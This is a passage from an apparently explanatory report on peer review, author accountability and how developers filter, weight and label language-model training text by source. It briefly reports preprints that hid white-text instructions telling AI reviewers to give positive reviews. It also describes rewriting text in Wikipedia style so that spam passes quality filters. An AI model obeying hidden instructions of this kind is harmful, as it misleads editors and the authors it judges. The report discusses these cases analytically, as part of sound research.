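One remedy is to hide authors' names from reviewers. In the trials that Bruce and colleagues pooled, this had no clear effect on how often reviewers recommended rejection, but an average could easily miss this kind of bias. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, the rejection rates for Smith and Inoua average about 44%, close to the 48% for the anonymous version, even though the two rates are far apart. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to physics journals whose publisher had begun encouraging authors to remove their names, and found that more prominent first authors were less likely to do so. When anonymity is optional, reviewers who know this pattern can take a missing name as a hint that the author is obscure.

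### Reviewers who had to sign

Journals have randomly assigned some peer reviewers to sign their reports. These trials come closer than the laboratory studies of anonymity to testing whether people write more carefully when they sign their work.

van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, sent each of 125 manuscripts at the British Medical Journal to two reviewers. They told one that the authors would learn who had written the review, and promised the other anonymity. Editors who didn't know which was which rated the reviews from 1 to 5. The anonymous reviews averaged 3.06 and the named ones 3.09, which is no meaningful difference, and both groups spent similar amounts of time on the work. But 35% of the people asked to give their names declined to review, compared with 23% of the others.

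Across several such trials, Bruce and colleagues found that signing improved reviews by 0.14 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the British Medical Journal's scale. Van Rooyen and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference smaller than 0.4 points wouldn't matter to an editor.

Signing had a bigger effect on verdicts. It cut the odds of recommending rejection by 44%, although the trials varied a lot and the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 67%. If anonymous reviewers would reject 48% of manuscripts, the central estimate implies that signed reviewers would reject about 34%. Reviewers who sign may read more sympathetically and notice merits they would otherwise miss, or they may see the same faults but hold back criticism to avoid making an enemy. The trials can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knew how many of the manuscripts deserved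 rejection.

Error detection is a better test of whether signing reviews improves them. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which researchers put deliberate errors into a paper and 221 reviewers commented on it. Reviewers whose names the authors would see were no better at finding the errors than the other reviewers.

Less controlled studies have found more favorable results for signed reviews. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of this research, judges the effects on quality to be neutral to positive, and mentions that signed reviews at one publisher were 15% longer. Reviewers there could choose whether to sign, and may have been more willing to sign reviews they had worked hard on. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found that reports were about 5% better at a journal with signed reviews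 than at one without, but the two journals covered different subjects.

Signing seems to have made reviews somewhat kinder, harder to obtain, and at best slightly more careful. This weakens the case that adding a byline makes a writer more accurate. However, the editor in these trials knew who the "anonymous" reviewers were and could stop inviting them, so the trials measured the effect of telling one more audience, not the effect of accountability compared with none. A later trial at the same journal tested a much larger audience by telling reviewers that their signed reports might appear on its website. According to EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), a summary from a European association of science editors, this had no important effect on quality but may have made reviews slower and reviewers harder to find.

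### The honesty paper

In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues published *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, one of the world's best-known journals. They claimed that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign it at the top, before answering, rather than at the bottom. The paper had five named authors, several of them famous, and had passed peer review. It was excellent training text by every signal discussed so far.

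Its most striking evidence came from a car insurance company. Customers reported their own mileage and had a reason to understate it, because people who drive more pay more. Across 13,488 policies, customers who signed at the top of the form appeared to have driven about 10% further, which the researchers took as a sign of greater honesty. Governments and companies tried moving the signature to the top of their own forms.

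In 2020 all five authors, with two colleagues, reported in the same journal that they had repeated one of the original laboratory experiments and found no benefit from signing first. The repeat had 1,235 participants, about 12 times as many as the original. They also went back to the insurance data and found that the two groups' odometer readings from before anyone had signed the form differed by about 15,000 miles on average. Random assignment of thousands of people should not produce a gap that large. They published the data so that others could examine it.

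In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, showed that the insurance data could not be real. The reported distances driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with none higher, so driving 1,000 miles was about as common as driving 15,000 or 49,000. People tend to round their mileage, and the earlier readings contained many round numbers, but the later ones did not. About half of the earlier readings were in a different font, and they looked like copies of the other half with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added. PNAS retracted the paper the next month. Dan Ariely, the only author who had dealt with the insurer, denied fabricating anything.

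In 2023 the same bloggers reported signs of tampering in a different author's data, Francesca Gino's, from one of the paper's laboratory experiments. She denied tampering with the data and sued the bloggers and Harvard, her employer. A judge dismissed the defamation claims, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

The reviewers in 2012 had a fluent description of an experiment and a table of averages. The fonts and the missing round numbers were in a spreadsheet that the journal did not publish until eight years later. Naming the authors did not prevent the fraud, whoever committed it. The possible punishment was severe, but the chance of getting caught was tiny as long as nobody opened the file. Having five authors may have made detection less likely, if each assumed that whoever supplied the data had checked it.

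When people began to doubt the paper's claim that signing first makes people honest, it helped that the authors were named. People could ask them for the data and establish who had handled which file. The authors also had reputations to protect, which gave them a reason to retest the claim in public. None of this would be possible if an anonymous post had made the same claim.

But the investigators who found most of the evidence in 2021 chose to stay anonymous. The bloggers published it under their own names, and they were the ones later sued over related work. If the investigators had not found named colleagues willing to take that risk, a developer who gave little weight to anonymous criticism could easily have undervalued theirs, even though it was right.

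Retraction doesn't remove a claim from the web either. News stories and business advice from before 2021 still repeat the finding, and a model may be trained on many of those for every copy of the retraction notice. A developer can use public lists to find and delete retracted papers, but finding every article based on them would be much harder. This case shows that a false paper can have every mark of accountability and still go nine years without being retracted, though it doesn't show how common fabrication is.

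### When reviewing becomes machine-written too

Journals receive more manuscripts when papers take less effort to write, and Bergstrom and Gross argue that a rise in submissions can lead to further rises. Editors run out of good reviewers and turn to less suitable ones, decisions become more random, and authors with weak papers then have more reason to submit them. arXiv, which doesn't conduct peer review, has responded to the increase with its cap on submissions, but most journals and conferences still need someone to read each paper.

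This feedback loop comes from a model, and the one direct comparison over time doesn't show it. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021, yet the two committees disagreed about as often in the second experiment as in the first. Both experiments predate ChatGPT, however, so reviewers presumably still had to write their own reviews.

Some reviewers now appear to use language models to write their reports. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, examined about 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. It classified 21% of them as fully machine-generated and found some sign of AI use in more than half. Only about 1% of the submitted papers appeared to be fully machine-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and a reviewer may read a paper carefully and then use a model to tidy up the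 report. But if the figures are even roughly correct, some papers that took months to write received reviews that a model generated in a few seconds.

AI can also help reviewers who do read the paper. In a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025, the organisers used a language model to privately alert reviewers to vague or mistaken comments in their reviews. About 27% of those who received this feedback revised their reviews. Like adding the statistician, this gives a human reviewer a second check on a specific weakness.

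Replacing the human reviewer with a model is riskier, partly because the damage would be hard to see. If two committees pasted the same paper into the same model, they would agree more often than the NeurIPS committees did, even if the model was wrong. Authors have already tried to exploit AI reviewing. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions, some in white text, for any AI reviewer to give a positive review.

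## Filtering and weighting training text by its source

Signatures, editing and publication costs can affect a model only if its developer uses them when choosing training text. Nobody can read trillions of words, so a program has to choose, based on the text and its web address. Researchers test these programs by training models on the text each program selects and comparing the models' scores.

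The benchmark scores measure capability, not honesty, so a model could get every question right and still tell users whatever they want to hear. Common benchmarks include MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday situation.

### From web crawl to training set

For *DataComp-LM*, researchers trained models on many different selections from the same pool of 200 billion web documents (240 trillion tokens), taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Some publishers are missing from crawls like this because they refuse access. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that site owners had completely blocked crawlers from 5% of the text in C4, an older web collection, and that better-maintained sites were disproportionately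 likely to have done so.

The next step is to extract the main text from each page and discard menus and advertisements. Doing this well raised the average test score in *DataComp-LM* from 20.7 to at least 24.1, but extraction can also remove evidence of a text's source. When the researchers ran two extraction programs on a 1990 New York Times list of antiques markets, one kept the newspaper's name and the date. The other program's output began with the list, leaving a filter no evidence that a newspaper had published it.

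Developers then remove duplicates, but the number of copies may itself be a sign of quality. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) took an already filtered collection and kept one copy of each document that had at least seven near-identical copies, discarding over 96% of the documents. A model trained on the documents they kept averaged 45.8 on 22 tests, compared with 44.4 for one trained on a random sample, though it did slightly worse on MMLU. Perhaps people copy pages they find useful, in which case the number of copies would partly reflect readers' judgments.

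Simple rules then remove spam, and a quality filter scores the remaining pages. *DataComp-LM* kept the top 10% of these pages, and its final collection contained 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the original pool. Finally, developers may mix the web text with other sources, such as books or computer code.

A developer can use a document's source in three ways during this process:

- A hard cut accepts or rejects whole sites. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, for example, accepted pages from a list of government and international sites.
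- A sampling weight makes the model read text from some sources more often than text from others.
- A reference set from trusted sources teaches a quality filter which pages to keep.

When a filter is trained on a reference set, the source of a text matters only during that training, so the filter can later accept an anonymous post that resembles the reference text. Labeling text by source is a separate method because it doesn't change which text the language model is trained on.

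### What a weight does

During pretraining, the model adjusts to reduce its average error at predicting text. If the text comes from several sources, that average is

L = Σ wₛ × Lₛ

where wₛ is the share of training tokens that come from source s, and Lₛ is the model's mean prediction error on that source. The shares add up to 1. Giving a source a larger share makes errors on its text count for more, so the model learns to predict that text better, usually at some expense to the rest.

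Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens and enough computing power to train on that many. Ten billion are edited and signed, 30 billion come from people with durable pseudonyms, and 60 billion have no known author. The developer multiplies these amounts by 4, 1 and 0.5, respectively. Suppose also that 80%, 60% and 40% of the text, respectively, is careful. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them.

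| Text | Available (billions of tokens) | Multiplier | Tokens read (billions) | Careful tokens read (billions) | Different careful tokens read (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited and signed | 10 | 4 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Durable pseudonyms | 30 | 1 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Unattributed | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | | 100 | 62 | 38 |

Without weights, the model would be trained on all the text once, and 50% of that text would be carefully written. The weights raise this share to 62%. However, they also include the signed text four times and leave out half of the unattributed text, so the amount of distinct careful text falls from 50 billion tokens to 38 billion. That text comes from fewer authors and probably covers fewer subjects.

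A category can have the highest rate of careful text and still contain only a small share of the total. Of the 50 billion careful tokens the developer started with, 42 billion (84%) were outside the signed category. The Mumsnet thread in the tirzepatide example would be in one of the other two categories.

The gain of 12 percentage points depends only on the difference between signed and unattributed text, because the weights move 30% of the training budget from one to the other and leave the pseudonymous share unchanged:

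gain = 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.12

If the gap were 5 percentage points instead of 40, the careful share would rise by only 1.5 points, and the model would still have to train on the signed text four times. Carneiro and colleagues found that peer review improved the completeness of biology preprints by about 5 points. That is a different measure, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume a gap of 40 points.

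### How often a model can reread the same text

The number of times a model reads a source is

r = h × D / S

where h is the source's share of training, D is the total number of training tokens and S is the amount of text available from that source. In the example, r is 0.4 × 100 / 10 = 4. If the developer trained on a trillion tokens with the same shares, but could find no more signed text, r would be 40.

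As Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that rereading a whole collection up to about four times is nearly as good as reading new text. Further readings gave meaningful gains up to about 16, and the gains ended at about 40. The study's formula for the value of r readings, measured in readings of fresh text, is

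value = 1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))

where k is a constant to fit by experiment. If k were 15, four readings would be worth 3.7 readings of fresh text. Forty would be worth only 14.9, and no number of readings could be worth more than 16.

This formula overestimates the value of very heavy repetition, because it never predicts that another reading will do harm. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that when text was repeated too many times, the model's error began to rise instead of levelling off. The usual explanation is overfitting, in which a model memorises particular documents instead of learning patterns that apply to others. Repeating the signed text also repeats any false claims in it. In the example, the model would read the retracted paper on honesty four times, like everything else in its category.

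Developers can repeat scarce text more times in training if they mix it with fresh text. Sedova and colleagues ran over 2,000 training experiments on such mixtures and found that the scarce source could usefully be repeated 15 to 20 times. But their largest model had only 805 million parameters, and the best number of repetitions fell as models grew. They measured success by how well the model predicted the scarce kind of text, such as German in a mostly English mixture. A developer who wants a good general assistant might do better with fewer repetitions.

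Training repeatedly on good text can produce a better model than training once on a larger amount of mediocre text. Fang and colleagues found that ten passes over the top-scoring 10% of a web collection produced a better model than one pass over the whole collection, but only after they increased weight decay, a training setting that discourages memorisation. Repetition still lowered performance compared with new filtered text. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.550 when trained on new text from the filtered collection, and 0.523 when trained ten times on a tenth as much text. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German-language models trained 3.6 times on a selection of information-dense text similarly outperformed models trained once on more varied text.

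It is unclear whether high-quality text can be repeated more often in training than low-quality text. In tests for *MiniMax-01* (2025), low-quality text lost much of its value after two passes, while high-quality text remained useful for up to four. Fang and colleagues found no sign that better datasets could be repeated more. Size also seems to matter, since *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that larger datasets tolerate more passes. This puts signed text at a disadvantage if it is the smallest category.

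A developer can accept slightly worse text instead of rereading a narrow selection. Sedova and colleagues tested this by varying how strictly they filtered a web collection. After 30 billion training tokens, the model's error on the filter's reference text was 2.80 with the top 1% of pages as the preferred selection and 2.33 with the top 10%. In the invented example, the developer could combine signed and pseudonymous text into one preferred category and give it 70% of the training budget. The careful share would fall from 62% to 57.5%, but a trillion-token run would go through the preferred text 17.5 times instead of 40.

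Small trial runs can be very misleading about which weights to use, as *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows. A trial with a sixteenth of the example's budget would train on 6.25 billion tokens, 2.5 billion of them signed. That is only a quarter of the available signed text, so none of it would be repeated and the trial would not reveal the effects of repetition. Cutting the supply of signed text to a sixteenth as well fixes this, because the trial then uses that text four times, as the full run would.

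Zhou and colleagues tested this on mixtures of ordinary web pages with either Wikipedia's best articles or abstracts from biomedical papers. For their largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, an ordinary trial overestimated the best share of Wikipedia by 85 percentage points, while a trial with matched repetition was off by 10 points. Matching repetition made predictions from a single trial worse for their smallest model but better for all the larger ones. Anyone who reports that extra signed text helped a model in a small experiment should therefore say how many times the model trained on it.

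### The reference set that beat Wikipedia

*DataComp-LM* compared several reference sets, including one like GPT-3's. The researchers trained the same simple filter on each set, kept the top 10% of web pages, and trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on those pages. They averaged each model's scores on 22 tests, scaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score.

| Reference set | Average score |
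|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (like GPT-3's) | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

Explain Like I'm Five is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Most people there use invented names, and answering takes little time. The researchers used the highest-voted answer to each question if it scored at least 5. At first sight, pseudonymous questions and answers worked better than edited books and an encyclopedia monitored by thousands of editors.

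But the Reddit posts made up only half of the winning set. The other half, OpenHermes 2.5, is a collection of instructions and responses written by language models, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The comparison shows that a reference set can work very well without named authors or editors, but not how much each half contributed, because it tested them together.

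The winning set may also have done better because it resembled the tests. Questions with clear answers look more like an exam than a novel does. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* used ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, both as a reference set and as the test. ARC-Easy produced better scores than any other reference set it tried.

The same researchers found that these filters don't simply pick the pages most like the reference text. An ideal filter of this kind gives a page the score

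score = R / (R + W)

where R is how likely such a page is in the reference set and W is how likely it is on the ordinary web. Suppose that page A has R = 0.010 and W = 0.005, and page B has R = 0.002 and W = 0.0002. Page A is five times as typical of the reference set, but it scores 0.67 while page B scores 0.91, because pages like B are so rare on the web. If a developer used signed journalism as the reference set, the filter might therefore favour its most unusual features over the plain reporting that makes up most of it.

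This helps explain why filtered web text sometimes produced better models than the reference text. It also means a developer can't make a model's training text resemble signed text just by training the filter on signed text.

*DataComp-LM* tests a filter that uses only a page's source. PageRank scores a site by how many other sites link to it, giving more weight to links from sites that are themselves well linked. With a smaller model, keeping only the fifth of pages from the highest-ranked sites gave a score of 26.1, compared with 27.5 without the filter. None of the five PageRank bands did better than a random sample of all of them. But PageRank measures popularity more than accountability. A social network has a huge number of incoming links, even though most of its users will never have to answer for what they write.

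The researchers also replaced a third of the web text with sources that developers usually consider good: Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. This raised the average score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4, but lowered the score by 1.2 points when the web text was their own filtered collection. They tried only one set of proportions in this comparison and didn't repeat the runs enough to know how much chance contributed. Still, curated sources seem most useful to developers who haven't filtered their web text well.

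### Filters that look for educational text

Many recent filters select for educational value rather than resemblance to a trusted source. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, researchers had a large language model score sample pages from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller program to imitate those scores. Developers now often combine filters. *IMU-1* (2026) started with the *DataComp-LM* collection, which had already passed the filter trained on Reddit posts and OpenHermes. It then kept pages with an educational score above 2.75 and raised the threshold to 3.2 later in training.

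One of the newest filters, *Edu-QuRating* (2026), learns from comparisons between pairs of documents on several dimensions of educational value. When researchers trained models under the same conditions, every mixture that used it scored higher than one built on FineWeb-Edu. The best scored 0.3962, and another, which was 35% *DataComp-LM* text, scored 0.3961. Such small differences could easily be due to chance, since the researchers trained each model only once.

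Filters like these score a page by how it reads, so people can imitate the writing that scores well. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores from two similar filters rose by more. Depending on the filter, roughly 5% to 7% of the text passed a threshold only after rewriting. The model may occasionally have added or lost information, but the filters evidently respond to style as well as substance.

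A spammer could use the same method to get text into a model's training data. A bad medical claim would gain an encyclopedic tone without anybody having checked it. That tone could mislead a program in the same way that polished job applications and scientific papers can mislead people.

### Collections with known sources

Some developers have built collections in which they know the source of nearly every document. They did so mainly for legal reasons, after authors and publishers began suing AI companies over copyright. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gathered text from 30 sources, all of it out of copyright or licensed for anyone to reuse. The sources include court decisions, patents, scientific papers and British parliamentary debates, but also chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system. Whether people may reuse a text has no necessary connection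 with how carefully somebody wrote it.

The Common Pile is one of the clearest public examples of weighting by source. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each source that was large enough, and gave more weight to sources whose models did well on tests. They assumed that the smaller sources were good. They aimed to train on no source more than six times in a run of one trillion tokens. An automatic method for choosing the weights did no better than the weights they chose themselves.

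Kandpal and colleagues found that a model trained on this Common Pile mixture beat models trained on other openly licensed collections in every test they used. A model trained on FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web text, did best on most of the tests. The Common Pile model was ahead on MMLU and the ARC science questions, but well behind on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues cite research suggesting that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport, which their collection mostly lacks. People write a lot of that material without pay or an editor, so weighting by publication cost would reduce its influence.

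They also trained a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It beat models of similar size and training length on more than half of the tests, even though those models were trained on unlicensed text. Doubling the training length without changing the mixture meant repeating some sources up to 16 times. The model remained competitive, but they expect it would have done better with less repetition.

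Nguyen and colleagues divide the text in MixtureVitae into three tiers. The first has explicit open licences or is out of copyright, the second is computer code from repositories with permissive licences, and the third is mostly government text. The tiers rank text by legal risk, not by how carefully it was written, and the first even includes text written by language models, as long as the models and their source material had suitable licences. After training on 300 billion tokens of MixtureVitae, a model with 1.7 billion parameters had roughly caught up with models trained on FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM. The synthetic exercises in MixtureVitae probably explain some of the model's strength in mathematics and programming, so this result isn't good evidence for the value of government websites.

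Common Corpus is much larger, at about two trillion tokens in many languages. Langlais and colleagues found that it shared fewer than 2% of pages with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb. A developer who only filters a web crawl would therefore miss most of it, however good the filter. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 0.797 on a grammar test, about the same as Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 (0.799). On two tests of common sense, in which guessing would score 0.5, it scored 0.526 and 0.541, while Gemma scored 0.594 and 0.593.

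Even records of where a text came from can be wrong. People sometimes copy a protected work and attach an open licence to it, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". They excluded the scientific catalogue OpenAlex and a collection of YouTube transcripts because they didn't trust the licence information. Langlais and colleagues used both. Kandpal and colleagues also found that many open-licence notices on web pages covered only a photograph, so they checked the thousand largest sites by hand. A label for author accountability would need similar checks, especially if it determined how much influence a text had on a model.

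### Rating sites instead of authors

The weighting example assumed that the developer knew whether each text was signed, pseudonymous or unattributed, but this is seldom easy to tell in real collections. Langlais and colleagues kept the web address, licence, language and type of source for most of Common Corpus. They used some authors' lifespans to check whether old works were still in copyright, but that doesn't help with recent forum posts. Developers who want to weight by accountability will usually need a substitute for authorship information, and for news the obvious one is an expert rating of the whole site.

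Experts agree fairly well about which news sites are better. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings from fact-checkers, researchers and rating organisations. Correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. After the researchers estimated missing values, a single scale of overall quality captured 68% of the variation in the ratings. They used this scale to produce a combined list of 11,520 sites.

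Agreement about the order of sites doesn't settle where to set a cutoff. If a developer excluded every site that scored below 0.60 out of 1, ratings from one group of fact-checkers would exclude 80% of the sites they covered, while Ad Fontes Media's ratings would exclude 29%. This is partly because they rated different sites, but raters can also disagree sharply about the same site. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the group of fact-checkers. A weight that rises gradually with the rating would be less sensitive to such disagreements than a cutoff.

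Site ratings also measure more than whether authors are accountable. NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate sites, gave 22 of its 100 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 12.5 for regularly correcting errors, according to *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024). Naming the people who created the content, with contact or biographical details, was worth only 5 points in the version that *ReCOVery* (2020) describes. A site with no bylines could still have scored 95. This may be an advantage for a developer who cares about accuracy, since the largest part of the score depends directly on whether a site keeps publishing falsehoods.

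A good site rating is harder to fake than a good writing style because the rating belongs to a web address, and rewriting a page doesn't change it. But someone could buy a respected site and use its address for other purposes, or pay a respected site to publish an advertisement that looks like an article. The old rating would then apply to text the raters had never seen. Lin and colleagues suggest recalculating ratings regularly to detect sites that are getting worse. A developer would also need to match each page to the site's rating from when the page was published.

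Coverage is a bigger problem. Only 8,776 of the rated sites were among the ten million most prominent on the web, which left more than 99.9% of those ten million unrated. Lin and colleagues also excluded Facebook, YouTube, WordPress, Blogspot and Medium from their analysis because these aren't normally news sites. A single rating for any of these platforms would make little sense, because reliable and unreliable authors can both publish there.

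A news site's rating may not fit all the text on it. Other sites often republish Associated Press stories, as Lin and colleagues point out, and some of those sites have poor ratings. If deduplication keeps the copy from a poorly rated site, a careful report gets a low weight. The opposite mistake can happen with the Huffington Post, which scores 0.72 on the combined list. A developer who applied that score to everything on its domain would give any 2013 reader comments that the crawler had saved the same weight as edited reporting.

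## Labelling training documents with their source

Any single weight for the Huffington Post will be wrong for either its reporting or its comments. A developer could avoid choosing a weight by keeping both and labelling each document with its source. In the weighting example, the developer left out 30 billion tokens of unattributed text. With labels, the model would train on all of it, including any forum thread with the only report of a side effect, and could learn what text from each source tends to be like.

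A source label might let a model learn more from the same amount of text, which several teams have tested. It might also make the model more likely to accept claims from careful sources than from careless ones. The proposal depends much more on this second effect, and experiments on it have had conflicting results.

### Web addresses as labels

The simplest label is the address of the site that published a document. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested it with a method they call MeCo:

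1. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with its site's address, such as that of the English Wikipedia.
2. The training procedure corrects the model only for its errors on the document. The model reads the address but doesn't have to predict it.
3. For the last 10% of training, documents have no labels, so that the model learns to work without them.

The last step is needed because users don't normally put a web address in front of their questions. A model that saw labelled text throughout training averaged 50.3 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when the questions had no label, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

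With all three steps, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so labelling reduced the data needed by 33%. Gao and colleagues also trained an ordinary model on a more strictly filtered selection of the same kind of text, and it averaged 56.0. Labelling therefore did better than discarding in this small comparison, but the text had already been through the same filter once, which left less for a second pass to remove.

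The gain varied across tests. Labels raised the score on one set of science questions by 5.2 points but lowered the score on a test of social reasoning by 1.6. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, though they found similar overall gains with other model sizes and other web collections. Of the ten tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring honesty, because it checks whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. Labels raised that score from 35.2 to 38.5, but the ordinary model trained on more data reached 37.8, so most of this gain was possible without labels.

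A model trained this way also responds to a web address in the prompt. On a test of common sense, with no worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7% when no address was given. Putting the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, before the question raised the score to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, an anonymous image board known for offensive posts, lowered it only to 53.6%. Unlike 4chan, Fact Monster publishes the kind of question that the test asks, so the difference between the two sites shouldn't be credited to accountability.

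The address doesn't have to exist. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each test, such as one for a fictitious quiz site, and these raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2. The same addresses made almost no difference to an ordinary model. Anyone who can write a prompt can therefore claim that it comes from a good source, and the model can't verify that claim.

Gao and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short passages, starting either from nothing or from Wikipedia's address alone, and scored their toxicity with an automatic classifier. Both models' passages were less toxic when they started from the address, and the MeCo model's toxicity fell further. The drop may be due more to subject matter than to politeness, because encyclopedia entries give their authors little occasion to insult anyone. The test did not measure whether the passages were true.

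### What a label has to contain

To find out how addresses help the model, Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, so that all Wikipedia pages shared one string and all 4chan pages shared another. The average score was still 56.7. Labels that described each document's topic in two or three words did about as well, at 56.6. Labels seem to speed up training mainly by showing the model which documents belong together.

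Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may identify which groups of documents are useful and learn more from them, or it may only organise the text more efficiently, without any information about which groups are useful. The results with random strings don't show which explanation is right, because a model could still learn from the documents themselves that pages with a certain string are carefully written.

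If grouping is what matters, a site's address is a poor label for accountability wherever edited articles and readers' comments share it.

Later studies reached different conclusions about which labels help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. With full web addresses as labels, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. Labels that gave a page's educational quality score, or its topic and format, produced no clear gain. The researchers also could not reproduce MeCo's improvement, perhaps because they used different text and testing software.

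Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then found that quality scores do speed up training if they are precise enough. Scores rounded to 3, 4 or 5 didn't help, while the same scores with an extra digit did about as well as addresses. They also took the addresses apart:

| Label during training | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9 |
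| Full address | 47.7 |

The part of an address after the site name often briefly summarizes the page, so the address gives the model information about content as well as source. All these differences are small, and Fan and colleagues say they still don't clearly understand why labels work.

On this evidence, a label with only three values, such as "signed", "pseudonymous" and "unattributed", might do little to raise a model's test scores. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment by researchers at NVIDIA and several universities, gives more reason for optimism. The researchers had a language model judge documents on their style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then labelled each document with one of five levels from low to high. When they pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with labels on only the mathematics and code documents,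 its average score rose from 43.1 to 48.7.

Five levels are hardly more precise than three, so precision can't be the whole explanation. The testing method may explain the difference. Cui and colleagues also put quality labels in the test prompts, and in a related experiment the advantage almost vanished without them. *Beyond URLs* tested its models with the label left blank. A coarse label may therefore teach a model to produce better text on request without improving its default output. That could still be useful, since a developer can add the request to every prompt without the user seeing it. But a language model assigned these labels by reading the documents, so a well-written but false document could get a high label.

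*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model of the same name whose training documents each began with a label giving their type (such as book, paper, code or web page), language, subject and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict the label as well as the text. After that, the developers kept the labels but stopped training the model to predict them, because they thought it had learned to use them. They still filtered the web text, discarding the two lowest of five quality tiers.

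A label can also mark what a model should avoid. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages only. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure steers it away from continuations in which the marker is likely to appear. The developer can therefore use the label without relying on the model to infer that marked text should be avoided.

### Questions without a label

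Most people will ask a model questions without saying what kind of source should answer. In an idealised account, a model trained with labels then guesses the source from the prompt and averages over the possibilities:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(s | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, s)

where s is a possible source, and the sum covers all of them. Suppose someone asks whether tirzepatide can make a person feel cold. Suppose also that the model would say yes with a probability of 0.8 if it were continuing a forum thread and 0.1 if it were continuing a journal article. If the prompt looks equally likely to come from either, the probability of a yes is 0.45. If the question mentions placebo groups and the model puts 90% on the journal, the probability falls to 0.17. The drug hasn't changed, only the vocabulary of the question.

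Labelling has a drawback as a route to honesty, because training rewards the model for predicting what each source would say, while an honest assistant has to combine what the sources say into one answer. Post-training might teach the model to do this, but Gao and colleagues didn't study how labels interact with post-training. Cui and colleagues kept the labels during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), where the average gains were only 0.8 to 1.7 points.

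Guessing the source can also go wrong when the prompt is short. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed this with an artificial language. Each sentence followed one of 32 grammars, fixed by five choices with two options each. In training, half of the sentences had labels that gave away some or all of these choices. The models then had to complete new sentences grammatically from the first few tokens, with no label:

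| Choices that the labels revealed | Correct after 5 tokens | Correct after 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 82% |
| Three | 7% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 83% |

Labels apparently stopped the models from learning to recognise a grammar from its first few words. With a longer opening, the labelled models did as well as the unlabelled ones or slightly better.

The effect is much milder in ordinary text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, address labels raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt included five worked examples, but only to 46.9 when it included none. Fan and colleagues found no collapse like the one in the artificial language. Still, address labels seem to help least when someone asks an assistant a one-line question, which gives very little evidence about which source the answer should come from.

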